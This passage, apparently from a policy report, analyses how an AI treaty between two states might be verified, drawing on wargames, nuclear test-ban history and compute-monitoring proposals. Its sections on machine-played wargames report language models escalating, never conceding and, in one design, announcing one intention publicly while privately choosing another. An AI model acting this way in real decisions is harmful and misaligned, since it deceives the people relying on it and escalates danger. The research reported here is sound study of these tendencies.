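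AsiaOne reported in mid-September that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. Later that month, the two governments agreed to a channel for AI incidents. It may serve a similar purpose, but they haven't said whether it covers military operations or how quickly each side must answer. It may also be unclear whom to call. In China, AI is a formal responsibility of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, whereas the United States divides AI security policy among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

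### What a treaty would change

A treaty could give the two sides an agreed channel with rules for using it. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to China, but none of the four groups had one during the game, so the exercise can't show whether they would have believed what China told them. A treaty could also require State B to reply by a deadline and support its reply with records. B would then find it harder to call a deliberate operation an accident, because it would soon have to produce logs that matched its story.

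State A might also gain a right to inspect. How much that right would have helped in the situations described so far depends on how long each lasts. In the Erehwon scenario, inspectors entered the site nearly six days after the request and left three and a half days later.

| Situation | Time available | Progress of an inspection at Erehwon's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operation against nuclear command | Minutes | Not yet requested |
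| Gap between the turns of Robot Insurgency | One week | Inspectors have been inside for about a day |
| Forbidden training run at the 150-megawatt site | 27 days | Finished, with more than two weeks to spare |
| China's programme in Two Moonshots | 12 months | Finished, with time for many more |

Inspections are therefore best suited to suspicions that develop slowly, like those in Two Moonshots, where players wanted proof and would have had time to get it. They would help little in the sudden incidents that Sisson and Jiang describe, except perhaps afterwards, when both governments needed to find out what had happened. Even in slow cases, an inspection might give an impatient government a reason to wait, or give a cheating government more time to finish.

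Third, a treaty would give an accusation legal meaning. In Two Moonshots, China broke no promise by starting an ambitious AI programme, so the players could only ask how dangerous it was. Under a treaty, they could also ask whether China had declared its data centres, a narrower question that they would be more likely to answer. They could impose a small penalty for a small breach without deciding whether China was an enemy.

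A legal accusation could also make the dispute harder to end. After formally accusing State B, State A would lose credibility if it backed down, and State B would have to fight a legal case as well as protect its reputation. The treaty might even raise suspicions about buildings that would otherwise pass for ordinary business investments.

None of these exercises tested an agreed channel, a right to inspect or a legal accusation. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players of Robot Insurgency might be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, which would at least show how people use better evidence. To study a treaty, RAND could keep the first turn and give half the groups a right to demand China's computing logs within 48 hours. It would also need a team to play China, free to hand over the logs, send only a few or refuse.

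## Controlled and machine-played games: do the results repeat?

RAND could turn Robot Insurgency into an experiment by giving a randomly chosen half of its groups the right to demand computing logs. Without random assignment, a game can show what happened but can't establish what caused it.

Suppose State A's team has no right to inspect and publicly accuses State B of cheating. The missing right may have caused the accusation, but so may an aggressive player or a facilitator who made the briefing sound alarming. A second game in which A has the right and makes no accusation doesn't show which was the cause. If teams make accusations half the time regardless of the treaty's terms, a pair of games will produce this pattern one time in four. With ten games of each kind, a gap of five or more accusations in the expected direction would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

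Repeating a game isn't enough to show the effect of a rule; organisers also need to assign the rule at random. If they give the right to inspect to the groups that seem best prepared, they can't separate the effect of the right from the effect of preparation. If they assign it by coin toss, cautious and aggressive players tend to spread evenly between the groups with and without the right. Organisers did not vary the rules at random in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising or in the six sessions that Predd and colleagues ran.

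In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) complain that most of the supposedly analytic wargames they have reviewed lack adequate statistics and control groups. They add that games give players a strong bias towards action. A team playing State A will probably want to do something about the data centre because they have come to play, so organisers need a comparison group with the same bias.

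### What players knew about a rival's AI

CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran an early experiment with random assignment in 2023 and described it in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which had promised to defend its small ally, Orange State, against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The organisers had scripted Purple's moves, so every player faced the same crisis.

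Two randomly assigned groups of players received briefings that differed only in their description of Purple's military AI. One group knew the AI's capabilities, which were on a par with Green's. The other group knew that Purple had such systems but not how it used them.

In the first of three rounds, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Purple then attacked two of Orange's bases, killing four of Green's advisers. In the last round, Purple struck targets across the region, including Green's early-warning radars. The organisers recorded how forcefully players responded, which part of Purple's command network they wanted to attack, and how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

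On most measures the groups didn't differ significantly. The exception was the military response in the third round, when the informed players preferred limited strikes and the uninformed players chose a more aggressive conventional attack, hoping it would end the fighting sooner.

This is weak evidence that knowledge of a rival's AI encourages restraint. CSIS reports six comparisons between the groups. If they were independent and knowledge had no effect, there would be a 26% chance of at least one looking significant at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95^6). The players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers.

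But the experiment could also easily have missed a real effect. In the first round, 60% of the uninformed players' choices were at level 3 on a six-level scale of forcefulness, compared with 36% of the informed players'. The difference might reflect a deliberate attempt to test Purple's reactions, but 29 people are too few to tell.

An inspection would supply roughly the kind of knowledge that only one group of players had. The uninformed players wanted to send more surveillance to learn about Purple's AI, though some feared that Purple would respond by deploying forces. Inspectors with an agreed right of entry might be less provocative. However, the informed players had also learned that the two sides were evenly matched. An inspection showing State B to be a year ahead could have the opposite effect on State A.

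### How a language model plays a government

Assembling experienced officials dozens of times is expensive, so some researchers have replaced them with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, explain how a model can fill every role. Their program, Snow Globe, keeps a written history of the game. Each turn, every player model receives this history and a description of its character, then generates what the character does. A referee model combines the players' plans into a story of what happens next, with instructions to include consequences that no player planned or expected.

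Players can keep secrets from each other because each can have a separate history. In the dispute over the 150-megawatt site, State B's history could include a forbidden training run while State A's contained only the satellite image. Each run would be different because the models' output is partly random. Organisers could play the dispute hundreds of times without gathering people in a room.

As a test, Hogan and Brennen had models play the leaders of two fictional countries that claimed the same province. Some leaders had instructions to avoid war at all costs, and others to pursue their national goals even if that meant starting a war. Each pairing played 20 games. Games between two peaceful leaders produced one armed conflict, games between a peaceful and a warlike leader produced four, and games between two warlike leaders produced 14.

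The order of the rates is convincing, but the rates themselves are imprecise. With 14 conflicts in 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 88%. Another thousand runs would make it much narrower, but the result would still apply only to one model following an instruction to accept war.

Each time a model referee writes the story, it implicitly sets the odds that inspectors will find a covert programme, whereas anyone can look up those odds in an exercise that uses dice. The model may also invent plans that no player made, as Hogan and Brennen found in their weaker runs. If it made up an offer by State B to admit inspectors, the rest of that run would be worthless as evidence about inspections.

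### Changing the instructions

The first widely cited results came from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. Eight model-played countries chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days, and every model tested escalated at first, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models lead nuclear powers against one another in 21 games. The models could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war, but none ever made concessions or withdrew, even when losing badly. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

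League and Dawson expected something similar when they set two model-played nuclear powers against each other in a border dispute, but the two sides avoided war. They did so again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The game ended in nuclear strikes only when that side had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

They suspect that escalation comes more from a game's objectives than from the models, but they played each version only a few times and don't claim to have shown it. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list. To separate the effects of the objective and the list, researchers could run games with both, with neither, and with each alone. At 50 runs each, that would take 200 games, which is practical with software players but not with generals.

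Time limits also mattered. In Payne's games, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended contest against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended contests and three quarters of those with a deadline. An inspection dispute has a deadline, since State B may finish its forbidden run in 27 days. A model that seemed patient in a game without a deadline could therefore behave quite differently as State A.

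Payne's design has two features that would suit a compliance dispute. Players announce an intention publicly and choose an action privately, so State B could promise access while deleting its logs. There is also a small chance that a player's chosen action is replaced by a more aggressive one, and only that player learns that this was an accident. State A would then sometimes confront a government whose innocent explanation was true.

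### Asking the same question five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measured repeatability directly. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied details such as which country was deciding, which produced 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times. All five answers matched on 43% of the questions about escalation and 65% of those about arms control.

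These figures sound worse than they are, because a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time on every question would produce five matching answers only 44% of the time. A single run would often give the model's usual answer. But on 24% of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others, so a single run could be badly misleading there.

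Restraint in a crisis didn't predict cooperation on arms control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that escalated least, but it refused arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven. Organisers who pick a model for State A because it seldom escalates may still get one that often refuses to cooperate on arms control.

The arms-control questions offered only two answers, to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" in a small sample, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. This matters for inspections because most of the bargaining is about conditions. If State B can only admit or refuse inspectors, the game leaves out managed access.

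### A blocked inspection in the Arctic

Models can also play against people. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from NATO countries played against ChatGPT, which took the role of Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform escorted by warships had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and the players had to decide whether it was civilian, commercial or military. State A has much the same problem with State B's building.

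When Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach. It also protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable undersea operations. A response combining a UN protest with staged footage split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument.

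This game came closer to a contested inspection than any other machine-played game, but Norway had no treaty right that both sides had accepted, and nobody negotiated over what the inspectors could see. The game was also played only once. The AI's instructions penalized escalation, which rewarded pressure short of war, so the blockade may reflect those instructions as much as Russia's likely behavior.

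Russia specialists who reviewed the game found the AI too logical and measured. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons or took the disproportionate risks they associate with the Kremlin. It also explained its decisions poorly, which made its intentions hard to read. This is a serious flaw in a compliance dispute, because State A spends much of its time trying to work out why State B has refused.

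Wolfe recommends giving the AI a clearly defined strategic objective next time. That would probably make its moves more purposeful, but an explicit objective also preceded the nuclear strikes in League and Dawson's game. Organisers who make the adversary more realistic in one respect should check whether they have also changed how the crisis ends.

### Why agreement between machines isn't realism

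If a model playing State A demanded an inspection in 900 of 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 88% to 92%. The interval would apply only to that model with those instructions, and would not measure how often a real government would demand an inspection.

Adding other models helps less than it seems to, because they may share tendencies learned from similar text. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of options that students at American universities had used in four simulations, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan. The models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second.

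Each menu had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models did little or no better than chance. They agreed slightly more with one another than with the students, and their explanations stressed stability and cooperation and included little adversarial reasoning. A model that plays State B this way may be too willing to explain the state's conduct.

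The students aren't a perfect standard either, because another group of students might also have disagreed with them. Without a measure of that disagreement, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the difference between people and machines. An earlier comparison, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), used a US–China crisis and found that models and human players agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended on whether they simulated a discussion between players or simply stated a decision.

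Repeated machine play is still useful for finding out how a game's rules affect play. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses it for this more modest purpose and doesn't claim that models behave like states. If State B's players exploit the same loophole in the inspection clause in all 200 runs, drafters can close it, whether or not a real government would have noticed it.

### An experiment on the 150-megawatt site

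The invented dispute could be the basis for a controlled experiment. Each team of four would play State A's president, intelligence chief, AI adviser and legislative leader. State B would follow a script, as Purple State did, giving every team the same denial and delays. Researchers would randomly assign each team to one of four conditions.

| Evidence | Treaty with a right to inspect | Treaty with consultation only |
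|---|---|---|
| Satellite image alone | 20 teams | 20 teams |
| Satellite image and independent customs records of a large chip shipment | 20 teams | 20 teams |

Players would privately write down the probability that B was cheating before and after seeing the evidence. The team would then decide what to do over three turns, in its own words rather than from a menu. Two people who didn't know the team's condition would record whether it had done any of the following:

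- **Demand:** it formally asked to enter the site, whether or not the treaty gave it the right.
- **Accusation:** it publicly said that B had broken the treaty.
- **Retaliation:** it imposed sanctions, suspended its own obligations, left the treaty or began a secret training run.

The game should end before any inspectors report. Otherwise the experiment could not separate the effect of having a right to inspect from the effect of what the inspectors found.

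The number of teams depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. Suppose that 30% of teams would demand entry without the right and 60% would with it. For a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed on each side is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39.

Rounding up to 40 gives 80 teams of four, or 320 players. The same teams can also test the effect of the customs records, because only half of them see those records. The calculation is based on teams rather than players because teammates' opinions are no longer independent after two hours of arguing.

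Eighty teams would be too few to answer every question. Retaliation will probably be rarer than demands, and detecting a fall from 25% to 10% would take about 97 teams in each group. Testing whether the right to inspect matters more when the evidence is weak would take over 300 teams in all, assuming that difference is as large as the effect on demands. The organisers should therefore name demands as their main measure in advance, so that they can't pick whichever of the three results looks best.

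Judging by RAND's Day After series, a large institution could run 80 short games, but it could not find 320 officials to play in them. Organisers could instead fill some teams with officials and others with graduate students, and assign each kind to conditions separately. They could then check whether the right to inspect affected both kinds of team in the same way.

Language models should play the game before people do, because a hundred runs of each condition might reveal that the script is unclear, or that State A demands entry every time, leaving no difference between conditions to measure. After the human games, the organisers could compare the two sets of results. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning, and this comparison would do that directly. If the right to inspect raised the rate of demands by 30 percentage points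 among people and by five among models, nobody should use the models to predict the effect of a different inspection clause.

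## Why evidence that satisfies experts may not satisfy governments

The proposed experiment could show how often teams demand an inspection, but a government also has to decide how much inspection it needs before it can rely on a treaty. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on this while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States asked for seven.

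### Three inspections or seven

The gap had once been much wider. In April 1963, President Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan reminded Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that the West had come down from about twenty inspections (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). Khrushchev had believed that an American ambassador was ready to accept between two and four. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the ambassador remembered mentioning only eight to ten.

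At talks on 22 January, the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin called two or three inspections a sign of good will, meant to help the Americans with their internal difficulties. Soviet negotiators never claimed that three was the technically correct number. William Foster, who led the American side, replied to Tsarapkin that inspections were a scientific as well as a political necessity, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*.

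The American number didn't come straight from science either. Tsarapkin's colleague Nikolai Fedorenko had argued a week earlier that Washington's willingness to halve its quota proved the original figure had no foundation (State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*). Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

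Seismographs could detect a large underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but experts had trouble distinguishing a small one from an earthquake. They relied mainly on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move upwards at every distant station, while in an earthquake it should first move downwards at some of them. If the signal was weak, background noise could hide the difference.

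Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that estimates of the number of ambiguous seismic events varied enormously. In 1959 an American seismologist testified that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, it was clear that the true number was about zero. American research in 1962 had suggested that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75, and more at lower magnitudes.

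A simple calculation shows how much these estimates mattered. Suppose inspectors choose unidentified events at random and always recognise a nuclear test when they visit the right place. The last two columns give their chance of catching at least one secret test in a year.

| Unidentified events | Secret tests among them | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 25% | 58% |
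| 12 | 3 | 62% | 95% |
| 100 | 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 100 | 3 | 9% | 20% |

If 40% is enough to deter cheating, as in the inspection game with the original numbers, seven inspections are enough in the first row but three are not. Either number is enough in the second row, and neither is in the last two. With better seismology, the governments could learn which pair of rows to use, but not whether one secret test would matter or whether they should worry only about a series of three.

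The Soviet side also wanted to settle the quota before the procedures, while the Americans saw little value in a quota of inspections that might prove impossible to carry out. Neutral countries suggested a pool of inspections to cover several years. A pool of 25 over five years, for example, would average five a year but let the United States use ten in a suspicious year.

The treaty signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It contained no verification provisions. Richards and Zavales doubt that enough senators would have supported a full ban, even if the two sides had compromised on five inspections.

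### Two kinds of sufficiency

Verification is technically sufficient if it can detect a significant violation with a stated probability and in time to respond. It is politically sufficient if leaders, legislatures and rival governments accept it as a basis for staying in an agreement or acting on a breach. Experts can test for technical sufficiency once someone has told them which violations are significant and how much warning the government needs, neither of which can be determined by an instrument.

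Governments have often accepted verification that was technically insufficient. From late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing for nearly three years while they negotiated, although nobody had built a network that could identify small underground explosions. The Soviet Union then resumed testing with a huge series that it had evidently been preparing for some time.

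Early inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Governments greatly strengthened the system only after Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

Better monitoring doesn't guarantee that governments will accept a treaty, either. By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists could monitor a full test ban as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Negotiators didn't complete such a treaty until 1996, and the United States has never ratified it. According to FAS, the CIA couldn't determine in September 1999 whether two events at a Russian test site were nuclear explosions, and this helped make verification central to the Senate debate. The Senate rejected the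 treaty the following month.

It is hard to know how many of the doubts about verification were sincere. The preface to a 1985 book by Krass warns that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable. *The politics of verification* argues that opponents of a test ban presented uncertainty in seismic monitoring as a fatal flaw because they wanted testing to continue. If State A's legislature opposes an AI treaty for other reasons, better evidence about the 150-megawatt site won't change its mind.

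### "Adequate" and "effective"

American governments have tried to define in a single word how much verification is enough. They used "adequate" for SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The United States had just lost its monitoring stations in Iran. The New York Times reported that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, expected it to take about a year to recover enough of the lost intelligence capability to verify the treaty adequately, which he distinguished from recovering all of it. The government could therefore accept the treaty while knowing less about Soviet missiles than its intelligence agencies would have liked.

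The clearest definition of adequate verification comes from testimony in *SALT II* (Milburn and Watman, 1979). They prepared it for a mock Senate hearing on the SALT II treaty, which 26 members of the Ohio Arms Control Seminar staged in June 1979. Milburn and Watman called verification adequate if the chance of timely discovery was high enough to deter a significant violation. They didn't require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because the United States could respond to ambiguous evidence with a question or a warning.

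Milburn and Watman argued that a new Soviet weapon would have to go through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50% chance of noticing each stage, it would miss all four only 0.5^4 ≈ 6% of the time. This calculation assumes the stages are independent, which may be too optimistic. If State B can hide the purchase of 107,000 chips, it may also be good at hiding the building.

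An AI exercise could copy the Ohio format. Organisers could give the inspectors' report on the 150-megawatt site to a team of legislators, including some who opposed the treaty from the start, and ask them to vote on whether State A should stay in it.

The Reagan administration changed the standard for verifying arms-control treaties from "adequate" to "effective". The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* calls this a more stringent test because it emphasised on-site inspection. In a December 1987 speech, Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms-control advisers, said the new standard required the United States to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. The speech is in the file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

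This is almost the same as Milburn and Watman's definition of "adequate". The access that Moscow would grant changed more. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles, American inspectors could count the missiles, watch their destruction, return to former bases at short notice and monitor a factory.

Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might still hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered hope of ruling this out, and the United States didn't want to give Soviet inspectors such access on American soil. He considered the risk tolerable because the Soviet Union couldn't test hidden missiles, train crews or maintain bases for them without being noticed. George Shultz, the secretary of state, said there was no such thing as "absolute, 100% verification", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Way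 Clear for Final Senate Debate on INF Pact*. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

Nitze's reasoning only partly fits AI. State B could hide 1,000 H100s without much danger to the treaty, since the chips would take almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations. But a finished model, unlike a missile, needs no test flights or bases. State B could copy it and use it in any ordinary data centre, so verification has to catch a forbidden training run before it ends.

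### How more evidence can lead to more doubt

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The agreement would provide warning rather than cap AI development. He assumes both governments want this, but a government that expected its lead to become permanent might not.

Daley's central claim is that the familiar problems of verification make one another worse. Inspections can reveal military weaknesses, as Coe and Vaynman argued, and Daley adds that AI can extract secrets from data that look harmless. Protecting those secrets leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents can then use the doubt to demand stricter verification, which threatens more secrets.

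For example, suppose that B has belatedly declared the 150-megawatt site and sends A hourly figures for the activity of its chips. A large training run would probably keep the chips busy day and night, whereas customer demand rises and falls with the working day, so twenty-seven days of steady activity would stand out.

The same figures show B's rival how often the equipment fails and how quickly the site can switch to urgent work. If the armed forces rent part of the site, a sudden change in activity might reveal preparations for a military operation. B also has to worry about what A, with better AI, could learn from the stored figures in five years.

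B therefore replaces the hourly figures with monthly totals. The site can perform about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 30 days, so a high total could come from one forbidden run or from heavy customer use. A's engineers report that they can no longer tell the two apart.

An opposition leader in A's legislature learns of this and says the treaty is unverifiable. To save the treaty, A's government asks for a record of every job the chips have performed. B has just withdrawn the hourly figures because they revealed too much, and job records would reveal far more.

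In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the least monitoring A will accept is rising while the most B will allow is falling, and soon no level will satisfy both. A better way of analysing the monthly totals might restore some of A's confidence, but B would then want to withhold the totals too.

Daley's main technical remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and that B should be able to check what it collected, kept and disclosed. He says it is conjecture whether this could work for large AI data centres against a determined state.

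The history of the test ban only partly supports Daley's argument. As American seismology improved, Washington asked for fewer inspections. Seismic waves can be measured from abroad and reveal little else of military value, so better instruments could replace some of the access that worried Moscow. The cycle Daley describes is more likely when the useful evidence has to come from inside the site, as it does at a data centre.

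### What monitoring leaves undecided

In his critique of *AI 2040*, Friedman makes the broader objection that monitoring can help show whether a country has broken an observable rule, but not why the country should keep accepting that rule as technology, leaders and relative power change.

*AI 2040* gives China access to published algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. These concessions would attract Beijing but might make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A version that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Proof that no forbidden run took place at the 150-megawatt site wouldn't resolve this conflict.

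Friedman notes that the scenario's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk is constant. He would begin with narrower obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse.

Another critic, who admires *AI 2040*, points out that even if both governments liked the deal, someone would still have to decide whether an anomaly is an accounting error or a sign of a covert programme. The threat of losing data centres can make deliberate cheating not worthwhile, but it can't stop an official from reading ambiguous evidence in the most convenient way. In many of the failures that *AI 2040* describes, the monitoring works and the people in charge explain the warning away.

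The critic wants leaders to commit in advance to telling the truth, taking responsibility for their decisions and repairing the harm they cause. These are good principles, but a rival government couldn't easily check whether anyone was following them. A rule requiring analysts to record their estimates before they learn which conclusion their leaders prefer would probably be more useful. Politicians may also pressure analysts. In February 1988, a newspaper cited unnamed sources who said that the American defence secretary had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate of the Soviet missile force. The article is in the same CIA file as Nitze's speech.

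### The case that verification can be good enough

Baker examined three types of nuclear agreement and found that the strongest verification system of each type had no known major failures. States made at most a few known attempts at serious violations under these systems, and inspectors or sensors detected all of them. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable challenges of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than those governments managed in nuclear arms control.

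Governments would first need affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing the data on them. Baker also recommends starting with an incomplete verification system that governments could expand quickly when they had the political will. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of more sensitive long-range ones.

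The nuclear record is encouraging but short, and an undetected violation wouldn't appear in it. Even if there had been exactly three violations and inspectors had caught them all, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 37%, because at that rate inspectors would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make verification harder. They assume that developers can spread training over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do. They also assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover.

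Even so, they conclude that governments could verify rules on computation in data centres after about five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited. One of their schemes combines simple monitoring devices in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have checked. At the 150-megawatt site, the devices might record evidence of what the chips had computed, and the separate centre could analyse it and release only a verdict on whether B had broken the rule. This is close to what Daley means by filterability.

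The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Governments would find existing chips through supply records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, then monitor how their owners used them. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council to govern the agreement, and each could still check compliance independently.

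At this lower limit, the 150-megawatt site could complete a forbidden run in about six and a half hours. Challenge inspectors could not arrive in time, so inspections would mainly be useful for finding the chips before a run began. The council could also struggle with a dispute between its founders. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the accuser nor the accused may vote on whether to stop a challenge inspection, so a council of two that followed this rule would have no eligible voters.

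Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out today, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. Proposals don't usually make this distinction so explicitly.

### Where the two sides really disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. Baker does not cover other reasons negotiations fail, and Harack and colleagues do not analyse in depth how an agreement should distribute its benefits. They could be right about monitoring even if Friedman is right that neither government would sign. In the earlier bargaining example, even perfect monitoring would not have made a deal possible between an unworried United States and a China that insisted on a 30-point share.

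Verification can make a deal possible when both governments like the terms and the main obstacle is fear of cheating, as in a stag hunt. Harack and colleagues are therefore right that verification gives governments more political options, as long as terms both could accept already exist.

Harack and colleagues disagree more directly with Daley about secrecy. They believe that large-scale monitoring of AI chips can be designed to protect everyone's privacy and security, while Daley considers this unproven against a rival state. Engineers could settle part of the dispute by building the equipment and letting hostile experts try to extract secrets from it. Settling the rest would depend on whether B's government believes the test results.

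The optimists don't fully agree either, mostly because they set different standards. Scher and colleagues say their agreement would work today, whereas Harack and colleagues say governments can't yet verify rules on data-centre computation. Scher and colleagues accept the risk that inspections will leak sensitive information because they consider a race to superintelligence far worse. Harack and colleagues want a system that armed forces could tolerate. A government's view of the danger from AI therefore affects what it will accept as sufficient evidence, even if its engineers agree with other governments' engineers.

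### What governments could agree on in advance

Evidence standards set before a dispute mainly address political insufficiency, because they make it harder for opponents to demand stronger evidence later. A treaty should probably define these standards by the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of guilt. In the Bayesian example, the same alarm led one government to put the probability that B had cheated at 32% and the other at 79%, but both could agree that the alarm was nine times as likely if B had cheated as if it had not. The treaty could allow a request for records after one such alarm and an inspection after two independent ones.

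But a fixed standard can preserve a technical mistake. In December 1961, the United States exploded a three-kiloton nuclear device in New Mexico. Seismic data put the explosion about 130 kilometres underground, when its real depth was about 350 metres. According to Richards and Zavales, inspection criteria the Soviet Union had proposed in 1960 would have classified the explosion as an earthquake. An AI treaty would need regular revisions, particularly if better algorithms let developers achieve more with training runs below the treaty's threshold.

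Joint technical panels are better suited to cases where the evidence is technically insufficient. They can measure how often a method works and what secrets it reveals, although their members don't always agree. In 1959, American, British and Soviet experts considered new seismic data and wrote three separate statements. A later international group did better, and Daley points out that it spent two decades testing ideas that negotiators eventually used in the 1996 treaty. He wants shorter cycles for AI, with independent replication and threat models that both sides accept beforehand.

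A panel could hide test runs among the ordinary work of a cooperative data centre and see whether monitors found them. To show with 95% confidence that a method catches at least 90% of such runs, the monitors would have to find 29 out of 29 (0.9^29 ≈ 5%). If each run lasted 27 days, doing them one after another would take more than two years, so the panel would need shorter runs or several sites. Even if the monitors found every run, a legislature could still reject the method because it might miss up to 10% of them in future.

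Graduated responses also help when evidence is politically insufficient, because they reduce the certainty that each step requires. According to a working paper from the arms-control group Deep Cuts, responses to violations are probably the weakest part of verification regimes. Daley suggests extra inspections or the suspension of mutual market access as intermediate steps.

Suppose any response brings State A a benefit of 10 points if State B has cheated, but does some harm if B is innocent. The response is worthwhile when the probability of cheating exceeds harm ÷ (harm + 10).

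| Response | Harm if B is innocent | Probability of cheating needed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra inspections | 1 | 9% |
| Sanctions | 10 | 50% |
| Leaving the treaty | 40 | 80% |

B's friend, at 32%, and State A, at 79%, would both support extra inspections, even though they disagreed about sanctions. Neither would quite want to leave the treaty. If leaving were the only response available, B could ignore a strong but incomplete case against it. With graduated responses, B may decide it can tolerate the milder ones, so a repeated breach has to lead to a heavier response.

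Deadlines help with both kinds of insufficiency. Suppose A gives B three days to explain the site, and an inspection then proceeds at Erehwon's pace, taking six days to gain entry and three and a half inside, for a total of 12.5 days. If A is equally likely to notice the site on any day of the 27-day run, the inspectors have a 54% chance of finishing before the run ends. Reducing the wait for entry to two days raises this to 69%.

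A missed deadline also gives A something simple to show its legislature. Few politicians can assess an argument about chip activity, but most can understand that B had 72 hours to produce its logs and didn't. The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would start the 72 hours without a political accusation. However, a deadline can pressure governments to reach a verdict before the evidence supports one. The treaty could prevent this by making further monitoring the default after an inconclusive inspection, so that neither side had to declare the other guilty or innocent by the deadline.
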